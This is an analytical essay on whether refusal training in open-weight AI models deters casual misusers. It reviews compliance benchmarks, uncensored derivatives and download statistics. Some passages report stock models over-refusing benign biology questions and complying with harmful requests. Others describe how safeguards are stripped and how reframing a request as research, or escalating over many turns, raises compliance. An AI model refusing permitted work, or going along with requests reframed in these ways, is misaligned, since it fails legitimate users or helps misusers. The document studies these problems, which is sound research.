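# Does refusal training on open-weight AI models deter casual misuse?

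## What is the argument, and who makes it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and training is the process that sets them. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights and comes as a file of more than 60 gigabytes. The smaller, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models too. Users get them from download sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face or the Ollama registry. They often download a repackaged copy, which is an existing model that someone has compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers and then re-uploaded.

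Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to continue text, using an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but doesn't consistently answer questions and may never have learned to refuse one. They then train it to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful ones, which is called refusal training. OpenAI's refusal training covered a wide range of content, including illicit advice, and also aimed to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. The stock model is the instruction-following version that the developer releases, with its refusal training intact. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves its knowledge in place, so a stock model that declines to write a scam email usually still has the knowledge needed to write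 one.

Besides refusal training, a company that keeps its model's weights private can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those controls run on the company's own servers, so they are not included when it releases the weights. Refusal training is included because it is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can alter them to undo it. Doing so is cheap and common. The result is an uncensored derivative, a copy that no longer refuses, and the developer can recall neither the derivative nor the original.

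One defence of refusal training on open-weight models is that it deters casual misusers, who want harmful help but put little skill, time or money into getting it. On this argument, such a person downloads a popular model, asks for help, is refused and gives up. Its proponents accept that refusal training won't stop determined misusers, who are willing to learn, pay or search until some model complies.

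### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Much misuse of open-weight models comes from casual misusers.
2. Casual misusers mostly run stock models.
3. Stock models refuse their harmful requests.
4. Most of the people whom a stock model refuses do not get equivalent help elsewhere.
5. Therefore, refusal training on open-weight models reduces the harm that people do with them.

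The conclusion depends on all four premises. If determined misusers do nearly all the damage, deterring casual misusers prevents little of it. If casual misusers run uncensored derivatives, they never encounter the original model's refusals. The third premise depends on the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers fully or in part. Where that rate is high, casual misusers who run the stock model get an answer anyway. And if a person who is refused then finds the same help from another source, which is called displacement, the refusal does little more than delay them.

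The weaknesses also multiply. Suppose that the first of the four premises holds in 80 per cent of misuse cases, and that each later premise holds in 80 per cent of the cases where all the earlier ones do. Refusals then prevent 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, of all misuse. If the rate is 50 per cent at each step, refusals prevent about 6 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show that refusals can fail to prevent most misuse even if each premise holds in most cases.

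Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what "casual" means. If a casual misuser were by definition someone who gives up when refused, the premise would be trivially true and the argument would prove nothing about actual people. Under the definition above, the premise may or may not be true, because someone who takes five minutes to find an uncensored derivative has still used very little skill, time or money. The first premise is also about the amount of misuse, while the conclusion is about harm, and a thousand half-hearted requests for a nasty message may do less damage than one patient fraud.

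The conclusion is only that releasing a model with refusal training leads to less harm than if the same developer released the same model without it. This can be true even if the model is insecure and releasing it was unwise. Showing that a skilled person can strip the refusals therefore doesn't refute the argument, which already allows for this.

### Support from public bodies

Published sources tend to support the argument one premise at a time, and in passing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, comes closest to making the whole argument. It says in one sentence that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. That sentence has no citation, though the sentences on either side of it do,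 so it is best read as an informed judgement. The same chapter mentions "casual malicious users" when discussing a different measure, the removal of models from hosting sites. It says removal puts a significant barrier in the way of many such users, though motivated actors can still find copies. This is at least a precedent for thinking that mild obstacles stop some people.

Even if the judgement about skill and incentive is correct, it shows only that many users will not remove safeguards themselves. The second premise, that they run models with the safeguards still on, does not follow, because somebody else may have removed them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point explicitly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. In this scheme, ordinary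 users do not modify weights, but they use published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways round a refusal. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and re-release it for ordinary users to download and run. Ordinary users would not even need to download the model if they used an intermediary, meaning a person or service that runs an uncensored derivative for others.

The other statement that defenders of refusal training might cite comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* discusses safeguards that a developer releases alongside a model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. The institute writes that users can trivially disable these safeguards, but that they can still be useful against accidental harm and harmful use by unsophisticated actors, and that they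 give other developers something to build into products. This is the argument from casual misuse, but applied to external filters rather than refusal training. On safeguards in general, the institute says only that people can remove them from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

The reasoning about external filters applies even more strongly to refusal training in one respect. A filter protects nobody unless the person running the model installs it, whereas refusals are already in the weights of the stock model that a casual user downloads. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply once weights are public. But the parallel is weaker in another respect, because one skilled person can make a ready-to-use uncensored version for thousands of unskilled people. The institute's remark is therefore a reason to take the argument seriously, but it is not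 evidence that refusals work in the same way.

Tse and colleagues also write that add-on safeguards "deter unsophisticated actors", but they cite the UK institute for this, so it should not be counted as a second independent source. Their framework was produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. The passage does not show that Z.AI endorses the argument about refusal training, because it is again about external filters.

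### What developers say

In its model card, OpenAI warns that "determined attackers" could alter the models to get past safety refusals, or optimise them directly for harm, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also says the models follow its safety policies by default. This fits the argument that refusals might stop less determined users, who leave the defaults in place, though OpenAI does not draw this inference in the card's account of its approach. The card also advises developers and businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. This suggests that refusals have a more ordinary purpose, such as keeping a firm's customer-service assistant from giving out illicit advice.

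For the gravest risks, OpenAI tested how capable the larger model could be made rather than relying on refusals. It tuned versions of the model for harmful biological and cyber tasks and concluded that even these did not reach the level it classes internally as "High" capability. It also found that on most of the biological evaluations, at least one existing, unaltered open model came close to matching the altered version.

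Thinking Machines, the newer American developer behind the Inkling models, is blunter. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published with the models in the summer of 2026, states that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release. The company built versions of its models that comply with harmful requests, tested them on dangerous tasks, and found that they offered no new help beyond what existing open-weight models provide. Yet it evidently still thinks refusals are worth having. It tested how the Inkling models respond to direct requests for harmful content, and it reports that outside testers did not find their safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models. The company does not say in the post whom refusals are supposed to stop.

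In May 2026, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice tested altered versions of Google's and Meta's models. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Google, in response, called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models and pointed to the safety evaluations it runs before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to it said that the company assesses what its open models can do before releasing them and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigation. In its account of its safety framework, Meta says that it evaluates models before and after applying safeguards and that the same standards cover open and closed releases.

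DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company acknowledges that the guardrails on its own service are not included in the weights it releases, so it will run tests without them on every model intended for open release, covering four areas of serious risk. Models at or above the level of the strongest existing open-weight model also need approval from an internal ethics committee before their weights are released.

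These statements are all defenses of decisions to release weights, based mainly on the models' capabilities. None includes the argument that refusals deter casual misusers. That argument is a reasonable reconstruction of why a developer might keep training models to refuse when it knows that people can undo the training, but it would be wrong to call it declared industry policy.

### The objection from false assurance

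Critics start from the same fact, that refusals are easy to remove, and conclude that they deserve little credit. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails trivial to remove and says that with current techniques it is more or less impossible to prevent the misuse of open-weight models, although it grants that there are as yet few examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that altering a released model takes little expertise or money and that thousands of uncensored derivatives already exist. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal once took a more informed and persistent actor and is now much easier for the average person. If Ethayarajh is right, casual misusers who could once do nothing about a refusal are gaining the means to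 remove it without becoming any more determined.

The argument so far implies that refusals are useless at worst. The more serious charge is that they do harm by misleading the people who decide whether to release a model or rely on one.

The argument's scholarly basis is *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper observes that developers of closed models combine training, content filters and enforced usage policies, and that none of these gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. With enough effort, people can remove any model's safeguards, so training designed to resist removal can at best make it onerous. The paper's research agenda for open-weight safety therefore leaves out ordinary refusal training, along with other measures that have no particular relevance to open-weight models. In *Powerful Open-Weight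 AI Models*, a talk on the same work, Casper puts the number of models that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards at about 7,000.

A developer may test a stock model, find that it refuses nearly everything harmful, and publish the result. The result is accurate, but it covers only one of the many versions that will soon exist. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would state explicitly that safety properties do not automatically transfer to derivatives. Tse and colleagues warn that even tests designed to measure how well safeguards survive tampering can make them look more durable than they are. A developer might therefore rely on a good refusal score to release weights it would otherwise have withheld, and nobody could recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global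 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. One mistaken release of such a model could do more damage than all the casual misuse that refusals ever prevented.

This is a strong objection to relying on refusals when deciding whether to release a model, but not to training the model to refuse. A developer can train a model to refuse and still decide on its release as though it did not, which is what OpenAI and Thinking Machines describe doing for the most dangerous capabilities. The argument from casual misuse and the objection can both be right when developers do this, but the objection counts against developers who do not. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's in 2025 without presenting comparable evaluations,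 and that no shared standard required them to. DeepSeek's new policy of testing models without the service's guardrails narrows this gap but may not close it, because removing the external filters leaves the refusals in the weights unless the testers remove those too.

Thinking Machines defends its release partly on the ground that models of comparable or greater strength in dangerous domains can already be downloaded. Bengio and colleagues describe this as reasoning about marginal risk, the additional danger that a release creates beyond what already exists. But this defense also casts doubt on the fourth premise, because if the same help is available elsewhere, a person whom the new model refuses can get it there. The other models may refuse too, in which case their capability would not help that person. Still, a developer cannot comfortably claim both that its model adds almost nothing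 to what misusers can get and that its refusals keep a great deal from them.

Critics can also argue that the effort would be better spent on safeguards that last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for interventions that stay effective after a model has spread and people have modified it. The leading candidate is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in work with two partners, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. Filtering may well be the better choice for specialised biology, but it is much less clear that it helps with casual misuse. Casper and colleagues review evidence that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole domains of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity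 or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Writing a threatening message or a fraudulent email requires no rare knowledge that a developer could leave out. Refusal training can be removed, but it is one of the few safeguards against this kind of misuse that a developer can put into the weights.

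## Do stock models refuse ordinary harmful requests?

Refusal training can deter casual misusers only if the stock model refuses their harmful requests. Researchers test this by sending a model such requests and grading its responses. Compliance rates for stock open-weight models range from almost zero to about half. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from which requests the testers chose and how they judged the responses.

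### What a compliance rate measures

Some responses are hard to classify because the model opens with a refusal or a warning and then gives the content anyway. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse, which the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism ran on 27 models. Full refusals made up 57 per cent of the responses, and mixed responses of this kind made up another 15 per cent. Grading by the opening words alone would have given a refusal rate of 72 per cent.

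The grader is usually another language model or an automatic classifier, because reading thousands of responses by hand takes too long. To measure how much the choice of grader matters, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 responses from two older Llama models, using harmful requests combined with an automated jailbreak, and ran eight graders on all of them. The resulting compliance rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Graders disagreed about which model was more compliant, while human labels showed little difference between the two. Some graders count any response that isn't a refusal as compliance, including an obviously absurd fake-news story, while others count only text that could plausibly do harm. One moderation filter flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

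Differences of this size mean that a gap of a few points between two models may come from the grader, but they can't make a model that refuses nearly everything look like one that refuses nothing.

Refusal rates can depend heavily on which requests are tested. Most models look strict when tested on blatant requests but lax when tested on technical questions with legitimate uses. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biological research questions to several models. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refused fewer than 1 per cent of the questions as first worded, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 per cent. But Claude also refused 92 per cent of the questions that the testers classed as benign, so much of its apparent strictness was overcaution. Refusal rates also vary by subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted requests into 14 categories of harm and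 found that models refused requests for specialised advice least often, at 47 per cent.

Test results can also depend on whether testers run a model's weights themselves or use a company's hosted service. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the refusals a model writes from those that come from a provider's filters on requests and answers. On one set of requests designed to detect excessive refusal, the filter accounted for about three-quarters of what would normally be reported as the refusal rate of Anthropic's Opus 5. A person who runs an open-weight model at home encounters only the model's own refusals, so a test of the hosted version can overstate how often that person will be refused.

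### Plain requests to stock and modified models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared 20 modified open-weight models with five stock ones on 50 prompts. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand, avoiding the best-known public test sets in case people had trained the modified models on them. The prompts are close to what a casual misuser would try, since 47 simply ask for something harmful and the other three include an unsophisticated attempt to get round the model's restrictions.

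GPT-5 graded the responses. To choose a grader, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and compared five candidates against those labels. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on whether the model had complied in 99.7 per cent of cases, and the weakest candidate, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed in only 68.3 per cent. This shows that GPT-5 consistently applied one person's judgement, but another person might have labelled some responses differently.

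On average, the stock models complied with 19.2 per cent of the requests and the modified models with 80.0 per cent. For harmful instructions, a category that includes writing a phishing script to deceive elderly people, average compliance rose from effectively zero to more than 75 per cent.

The five stock models were two Qwen models from Alibaba, one Llama, one Mistral and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The DeepSeek model complied with 39 per cent of the requests, and each of the others complied with 18 per cent or fewer. Without the DeepSeek model, the average falls to about 14 per cent. Even if the five were a random sample of all stock models, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 34 per cent. The sample was not random, since three of the five share Qwen ancestry, none comes from Google or OpenAI, and all are older than the leading models of 2026.

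The five controls therefore give a poor estimate of how often stock models in general comply. They are much better evidence that modification makes a large difference, because the 61-point gap is far larger than the variation within either group. However, many of the modified models had no direct stock counterpart in the test, which weakens the comparison.

Wan and colleagues tested two stock Llama models under an automated jailbreak, and also ran the same requests on versions of those models whose refusals they had removed. All eight graders found far more compliance in the altered versions, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

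The average of 19.2 per cent probably overstates how readily the stock models help with ordinary crime. More than a quarter of Sokhansanj's prompts test Chinese rules on content and data. One asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which a Western developer has no reason to train a model to refuse. However, the near-zero rate for harmful instructions is based on only a handful of requests, because the prompts are spread over about 15 categories.

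### The effect of a stated purpose

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot had less reassuring results for stock models. Each test was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. Around a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

Only 21 of the 27 models in these totals were stock open-weight models. Four others were closed, and two were uncensored derivatives, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives no separate total for the 21 stock models, but a rough correction is possible if each model received the same number of questions. Removing the two derivatives raises the share of full refusals from 57 to about 61 per cent. Even if the four closed models had refused everything, the 21 stock open-weight models would still have fully refused about 54 per cent of the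 requests.

Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the user presented the same requests as research, with the technical content unchanged. The two derivatives raise both figures because they answer almost everything, whatever the stated purpose. Without them, and again assuming equal numbers of questions, compliance would be about 11 per cent for a harmful purpose and 38 per cent for research.

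This weakens the case for refusals as a deterrent, because giving a respectable reason takes no technical skill. Many casual misusers may also leave out their purpose without trying to deceive the model, since few people who ask how something works announce a plan to hurt someone with it. The purpose is harder to hide when someone wants a scam message or a threat, because the text itself is harmful and they have to describe it to get it.

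Framing can also increase refusals, so a model that looks permissive can look fairly strict when the same subject is worded differently. In *RefusalBench*, DeepSeek R1 refused none of the biology questions in their original form but 31 per cent under one of four alternative framings, and Mistral Large 3's refusal rate rose from under 1 per cent to 36 per cent.

Tech Against Terrorism also found that refusal rates varied widely by topic. Models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and firearms acquisition. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. One likely explanation is that developers trained the models on the most recognisable threats. The low refusal rates for knives and guns are a concern for casual misuse,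 because an unskilled person can get these weapons more easily than they can make a bomb.

The pilot was in English and covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has listed. It provides little evidence about fraud or harassment, which would need separate tests.

### Which models refuse most?

The broadest comparison of recent open-weight models across kinds of harm comes from a developer, Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the November release of the American company's first open-weight model, Beam. The report compares Beam with 12 other models on 1,500 human-written conversations, 100 for each of 15 categories of harm. Forty of each hundred have several turns, and in about half of all the conversations the user tries to get around the model's limits, which makes the test harder than Sokhansanj's.

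The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused or redirected towards something safe. The second column is the unweighted average of the company's results across categories.

| Model | All categories | Fraud and deception | Illegal activities | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 89 | 92 | 92 | 83 |
| Muse Glimmer | 86 | 91 | 87 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84 | 85 | 90 | 78 |
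| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 81 | 78 | 82 | 67 |
| Inkling 1T | 79 | 79 | 81 | 64 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (14 categories) | 76 | 83 | 77 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 81 | 71 | 63 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73 | 76 | 67 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 75 | 66 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70 | 78 | 65 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65 | 71 | 62 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 64 | 50 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46 | 51 | 44 | 24 |

Reflection AI had an interest in Beam coming first and built the test around its own safety policies, so Beam's lead over the next few models deserves little weight. The company had less reason to favour one rival over another, and the gap between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Flash is too large for a quirk of grading to explain. The grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 600 responses. The grader counted a response as an answer even if the model spoke only in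 general terms and withheld the dangerous details, so the table overstates how much harmful help the models gave.

A casual misuser who asks DeepSeek V4 Flash for help with a scam or a theft will get some kind of answer about half the time. The chance is closer to one in eight with gpt-oss-120b. The third premise of the argument from casual misuse therefore holds well for some popular model families but poorly for others.

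Refusal rates can also change quickly within a model family. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 70 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 46 per cent for V4 Flash, and GLM-5.3 refused 73 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for GLM-5.2. But a stricter new release does not change the copies of the older model that people have already downloaded.

Nine of the 13 models refused biological-weapons requests less often than requests in any other category. In a separate test in the same report, the company gave the models 398 high-risk biology requests without follow-up questions and averaged the results of three attempts. Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent, Beam 65 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61 per cent, while the other ten each refused at most 36 per cent. These requests come from specialists and many concern research with legitimate uses, so the results are weak evidence about the typical casual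 misuser. They do show that developers have not necessarily given the most dangerous subjects the most refusal training.

Other tests agree on some families and disagree on others. *aiXamine* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4, gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 models were the strongest open-weight models on safety alignment, matching or exceeding closed models. Qwen3.5 scored almost perfectly on several of the paper's tests but markedly worse on two others. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi, among the safest, and ranked two Mistral models above only the uncensored derivatives. Yet Sokhansanj's Mistral control refused at least 82 per cent of requests. So a family that does well on one set of harms may not do well on another.

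The compression used to make repackaged copies could damage a model's refusals. Reflection AI tested this on Beam and found almost no change. The full-precision model refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 88.5 and 89.7 per cent for two compressed versions. The test covered only one model, compressed by its own developer, but the results suggest that a repackaged copy can remain a stock model for practical purposes.

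### What government testers found

The evaluations of leading open-weight models that governments have published in 2026 mainly measure what the models can do. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and all 32 in one of ten attempts.

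The testers did this before Moonshot AI released the weights, so they were using the hosted model. The assessment gives no refusal rate. A model that attempts an exploit in a simulated exercise might still refuse to help someone read a former partner's messages. Reflection AI found that Kimi K3 refused or redirected 67 per cent of harmful cyber requests in conversation. Both results can be true, because refusals may discourage a person who describes an obvious crime to a chatbot without affecting the kind of technical work that professional testers assign.

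UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on specific cyber skills and on simulated multi-step attacks. After Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025, CAISI measured its abilities in cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. Such tests provide only indirect evidence about refusals. A model that consistently refused would score badly, so good scores suggest that it did not refuse those particular tasks. The tests do not measure how often a model complies with ordinary harmful requests. The best current evidence on that still comes from academics, a non-profit and developers.

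### Asking once and asking again

For a person who makes one plain request, the difference between a stock model and an uncensored derivative is large. Sokhansanj found a gap of 61 percentage points across all prompts and at least 75 for harmful instructions. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the corrected figure for a declared harmful purpose was 11 per cent, against an average of about 95 per cent for the two derivatives, a gap of about 84 points. The gap is roughly 60 to 85 points for stock models that refuse reasonably well, but it may be 45 points or less for the most permissive, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

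Rewording a refused request narrows the gap. Suppose someone states a harmful purpose, is refused, and then presents the request as research in a new conversation. The first version succeeds 11 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent. By the second attempt, at least 38 per cent of requests will get an answer, because that many succeed with the research version alone. The figure could be as high as 49 per cent, the sum of the two rates, if no request succeeds both ways. An uncensored derivative's advantage then falls to between 46 and 57 percentage points. Trying more versions could only reduce it further.

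One model, Beam, showed the same pattern. It refused or redirected 94.7 per cent of clearly harmful requests but 83.4 per cent of those with an ambiguous or seemingly benign framing, so its failure rate roughly tripled, from about 5 to 17 per cent.

Sustained pressure within one conversation has more varied effects. Reflection AI tested the 13 models as agents, which can use software tools to act on a request. When the company placed them at a fixed point where the next step would be harmful, none complied more than 7.3 per cent of the time. It then had another AI system play a malicious user who began with a legitimate task and adapted over up to 15 turns. Compliance ranged from 4.4 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 52.7 per cent for V4 Flash. It was 47 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, one of the strictest models in ordinary conversation. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because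 the grader could count a single step towards the harmful goal as compliance even if the model refused later.

The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives similar results for four open-weight models working as agents. They fully refused 58 to 72 per cent of direct malicious requests, but only 25 to 50 per cent when the user escalated over several rounds. The escalation test had just 20 tasks, and the report warns against using it to rank the models. Still, if an uncensored derivative complies about 95 per cent of the time, by these figures it would comply only 20 to 45 percentage points more often than a stock model whose user escalates.

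None of these experiments followed real people. The 15-turn test used a persistent, adaptable opponent, and someone who goes to that trouble is less of a casual misuser. But a casual user could offer a better-sounding reason on the second try, which takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of how models work. If a user did that, the average stock model in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot would still refuse about half of the requests.

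## What do download counts show?

Refusals can stop casual misusers only if they run a model that still refuses. The second premise of the argument from casual misuse is that most of them do. Download counts, which model hubs publish for nearly every model, show that stock models are downloaded far more often than models labelled uncensored. But the counts do not show which models misusers run, and correcting errors in the counts would not change that.

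### What counts as a download

Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models, counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls this count "a very noisy metric", but also the best one available. A script that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads in a year, as many as 365 people who each download it once to try it.

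Programs probably account for many of the downloads. Software developers run automatic tests when they change their code, and a test that uses a language model may download it again each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. AI agents have also begun to download models for themselves, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. The same analysis puts downloads of one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, at about 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. That model converts text into numbers so that search software can compare meanings, and it cannot hold a conversation. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the company's users at 13 million in 2025, so the model had more than 100 downloads for each of those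 users.

People also download the same model repeatedly. Sokhansanj notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that a user who switches to a new computer or starts a fresh cloud machine has to download the files again. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 1,000 downloads came from 1,000 people or from one.

Other kinds of use add little or nothing to download counts. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once and then run its own copy indefinitely. An intermediary that runs an uncensored derivative for thousands of people may also add only one download. Hugging Face cannot count copies that people get from other hubs, such as the Ollama registry. Some repositories, the pages from which people download models, show no count at all, including 837 of the 8,608 that Sokhansanj collected.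 When a repository holds several versions of a model, one count covers them all.

Longpre and colleagues could correct for some of this because several of them work at Hugging Face and had access to its internal records. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which few people other than the developer are likely to have used. This reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000, which still accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

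Even after these steps, models from before 2023 had an implausibly large share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to outdated software that keeps loading them. For many of their results, they therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. They reason that a better or more efficient model usually appears within a year, so later downloads are less likely to reflect a person's choice.

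These corrections make the counts better at tracking which models are gaining popularity, but the counts don't measure how many people download a model. A script that fetches a new model daily can still add up to 365 downloads in the model's first year. The window also excludes people who prefer older models. This matters for uncensored derivatives, because one from 2023 may still answer everything, and someone who wants a threatening letter has little need for the latest model.

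Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to the original model and its developer. This is sensible for measuring Meta's or Alibaba's influence, but it counts a download of an uncensored Llama as a download of Llama. The resulting shares show how popular a model family is, but not how many people run its stock version.

### Thousands of repositories against one stock model

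Sokhansanj reports 43.1 million recorded downloads, as of September 2025, across 8,608 repositories that a keyword search had identified as uncensored or something similar. A single stock model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Both figures are all-time totals from Hugging Face's counter, so they are comparable.

Together, the models labelled uncensored therefore had only slightly more downloads than one popular stock model, and there were many popular stock models. Lambert and Brand put the Qwen family at 325.4 million downloads that September and Meta's Llama family at 323.7 million. Those totals include some base models and rest on older data from which Lambert and Brand had removed suspicious spikes, so Sokhansanj's figure can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of them. But the gap is so wide that stock models almost certainly had far more downloads than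 those labelled uncensored.

In some ways the comparison understates the lead of stock models. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads include those of repackaged copies of uncensored models, and more than half of the repositories contained files in a format made for ordinary computers. The 38.4 million covers only Alibaba's own repository and leaves out everyone else's repackaged copies of the same model. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August figures, Qwen had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into the format for ordinary computers.

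Such copies can be very popular. Longpre and colleagues found that one group that repackages other developers' models had 16.4 per cent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek, the most popular original developer, had 9.6 per cent.

The counts also miss people who use a model through a website or a hosted service. This probably lowers the counts for stock models more than for uncensored ones. Sokhansanj found that only one of the 529 models available through a major service was uncensored.

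Automatic downloads distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Developers tend to test their software with small, popular models, so programs probably inflate the count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than the count for an obscure uncensored derivative. The model's later download count fits this explanation. According to Lambert and Brand, it had 133.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, 95 million more than in September 2025, although Alibaba had released that generation of models in September 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. Some companies will have kept using the model because it worked, but it is very unlikely that tens of millions of people chose an outdated model in those eight months.

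Uncensored derivatives could have a small share of all downloads but a much larger share among people who download models for themselves. Suppose a hub records 950 downloads of stock models and 50 of uncensored derivatives, so that the derivatives have 5 per cent of the total. If programs made 90 per cent of the stock downloads but only 20 per cent of the uncensored ones, then people made 95 stock downloads and 40 uncensored ones. The derivatives' share of human downloads would be about 30 per cent. The percentages for programs are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

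Compressed copies suit ordinary computers, but their recorded share of downloads seems to be a poor measure of home use. Sokhansanj found that repositories marked as compressed had 10.1 per cent of the recorded downloads of uncensored models. The markings come from names and descriptions rather than from the files, and they look unreliable, since a single account that appears to convert and re-host models in bulk had 21.5 per cent of the downloads. Many models in the collection are also small enough to run uncompressed on a good gaming computer.

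### Why another count is much larger

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found a much higher total. They identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each, including one with more than 19 million, so these 25 had at least 43 million between them. That is about as many as Sokhansanj recorded for more than 8,000 repositories.

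The two papers looked for different things. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". People use "roleplay" for models that play characters in interactive fiction. Some of these models are uncensored, but others may refuse to help with fraud as a stock model would. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, but the results don't show that the whole collection is uncensored, because those 20 came from models that already looked altered. The keyword search also misses uncensored models whose uploaders used none of the words.

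Lin and colleagues traced relationships between models instead. A model's page often names the earlier model and the datasets its maker used. They used this information to build a graph of the links among 17,104 language models and their datasets. They then labelled 1,218 models and 89 datasets that they knew to be uncensored, and 82 datasets that were not. A machine-learning system used the links and descriptions to infer labels for the rest, on the reasoning that a model built from an uncensored model and trained on uncensored data is probably uncensored too.

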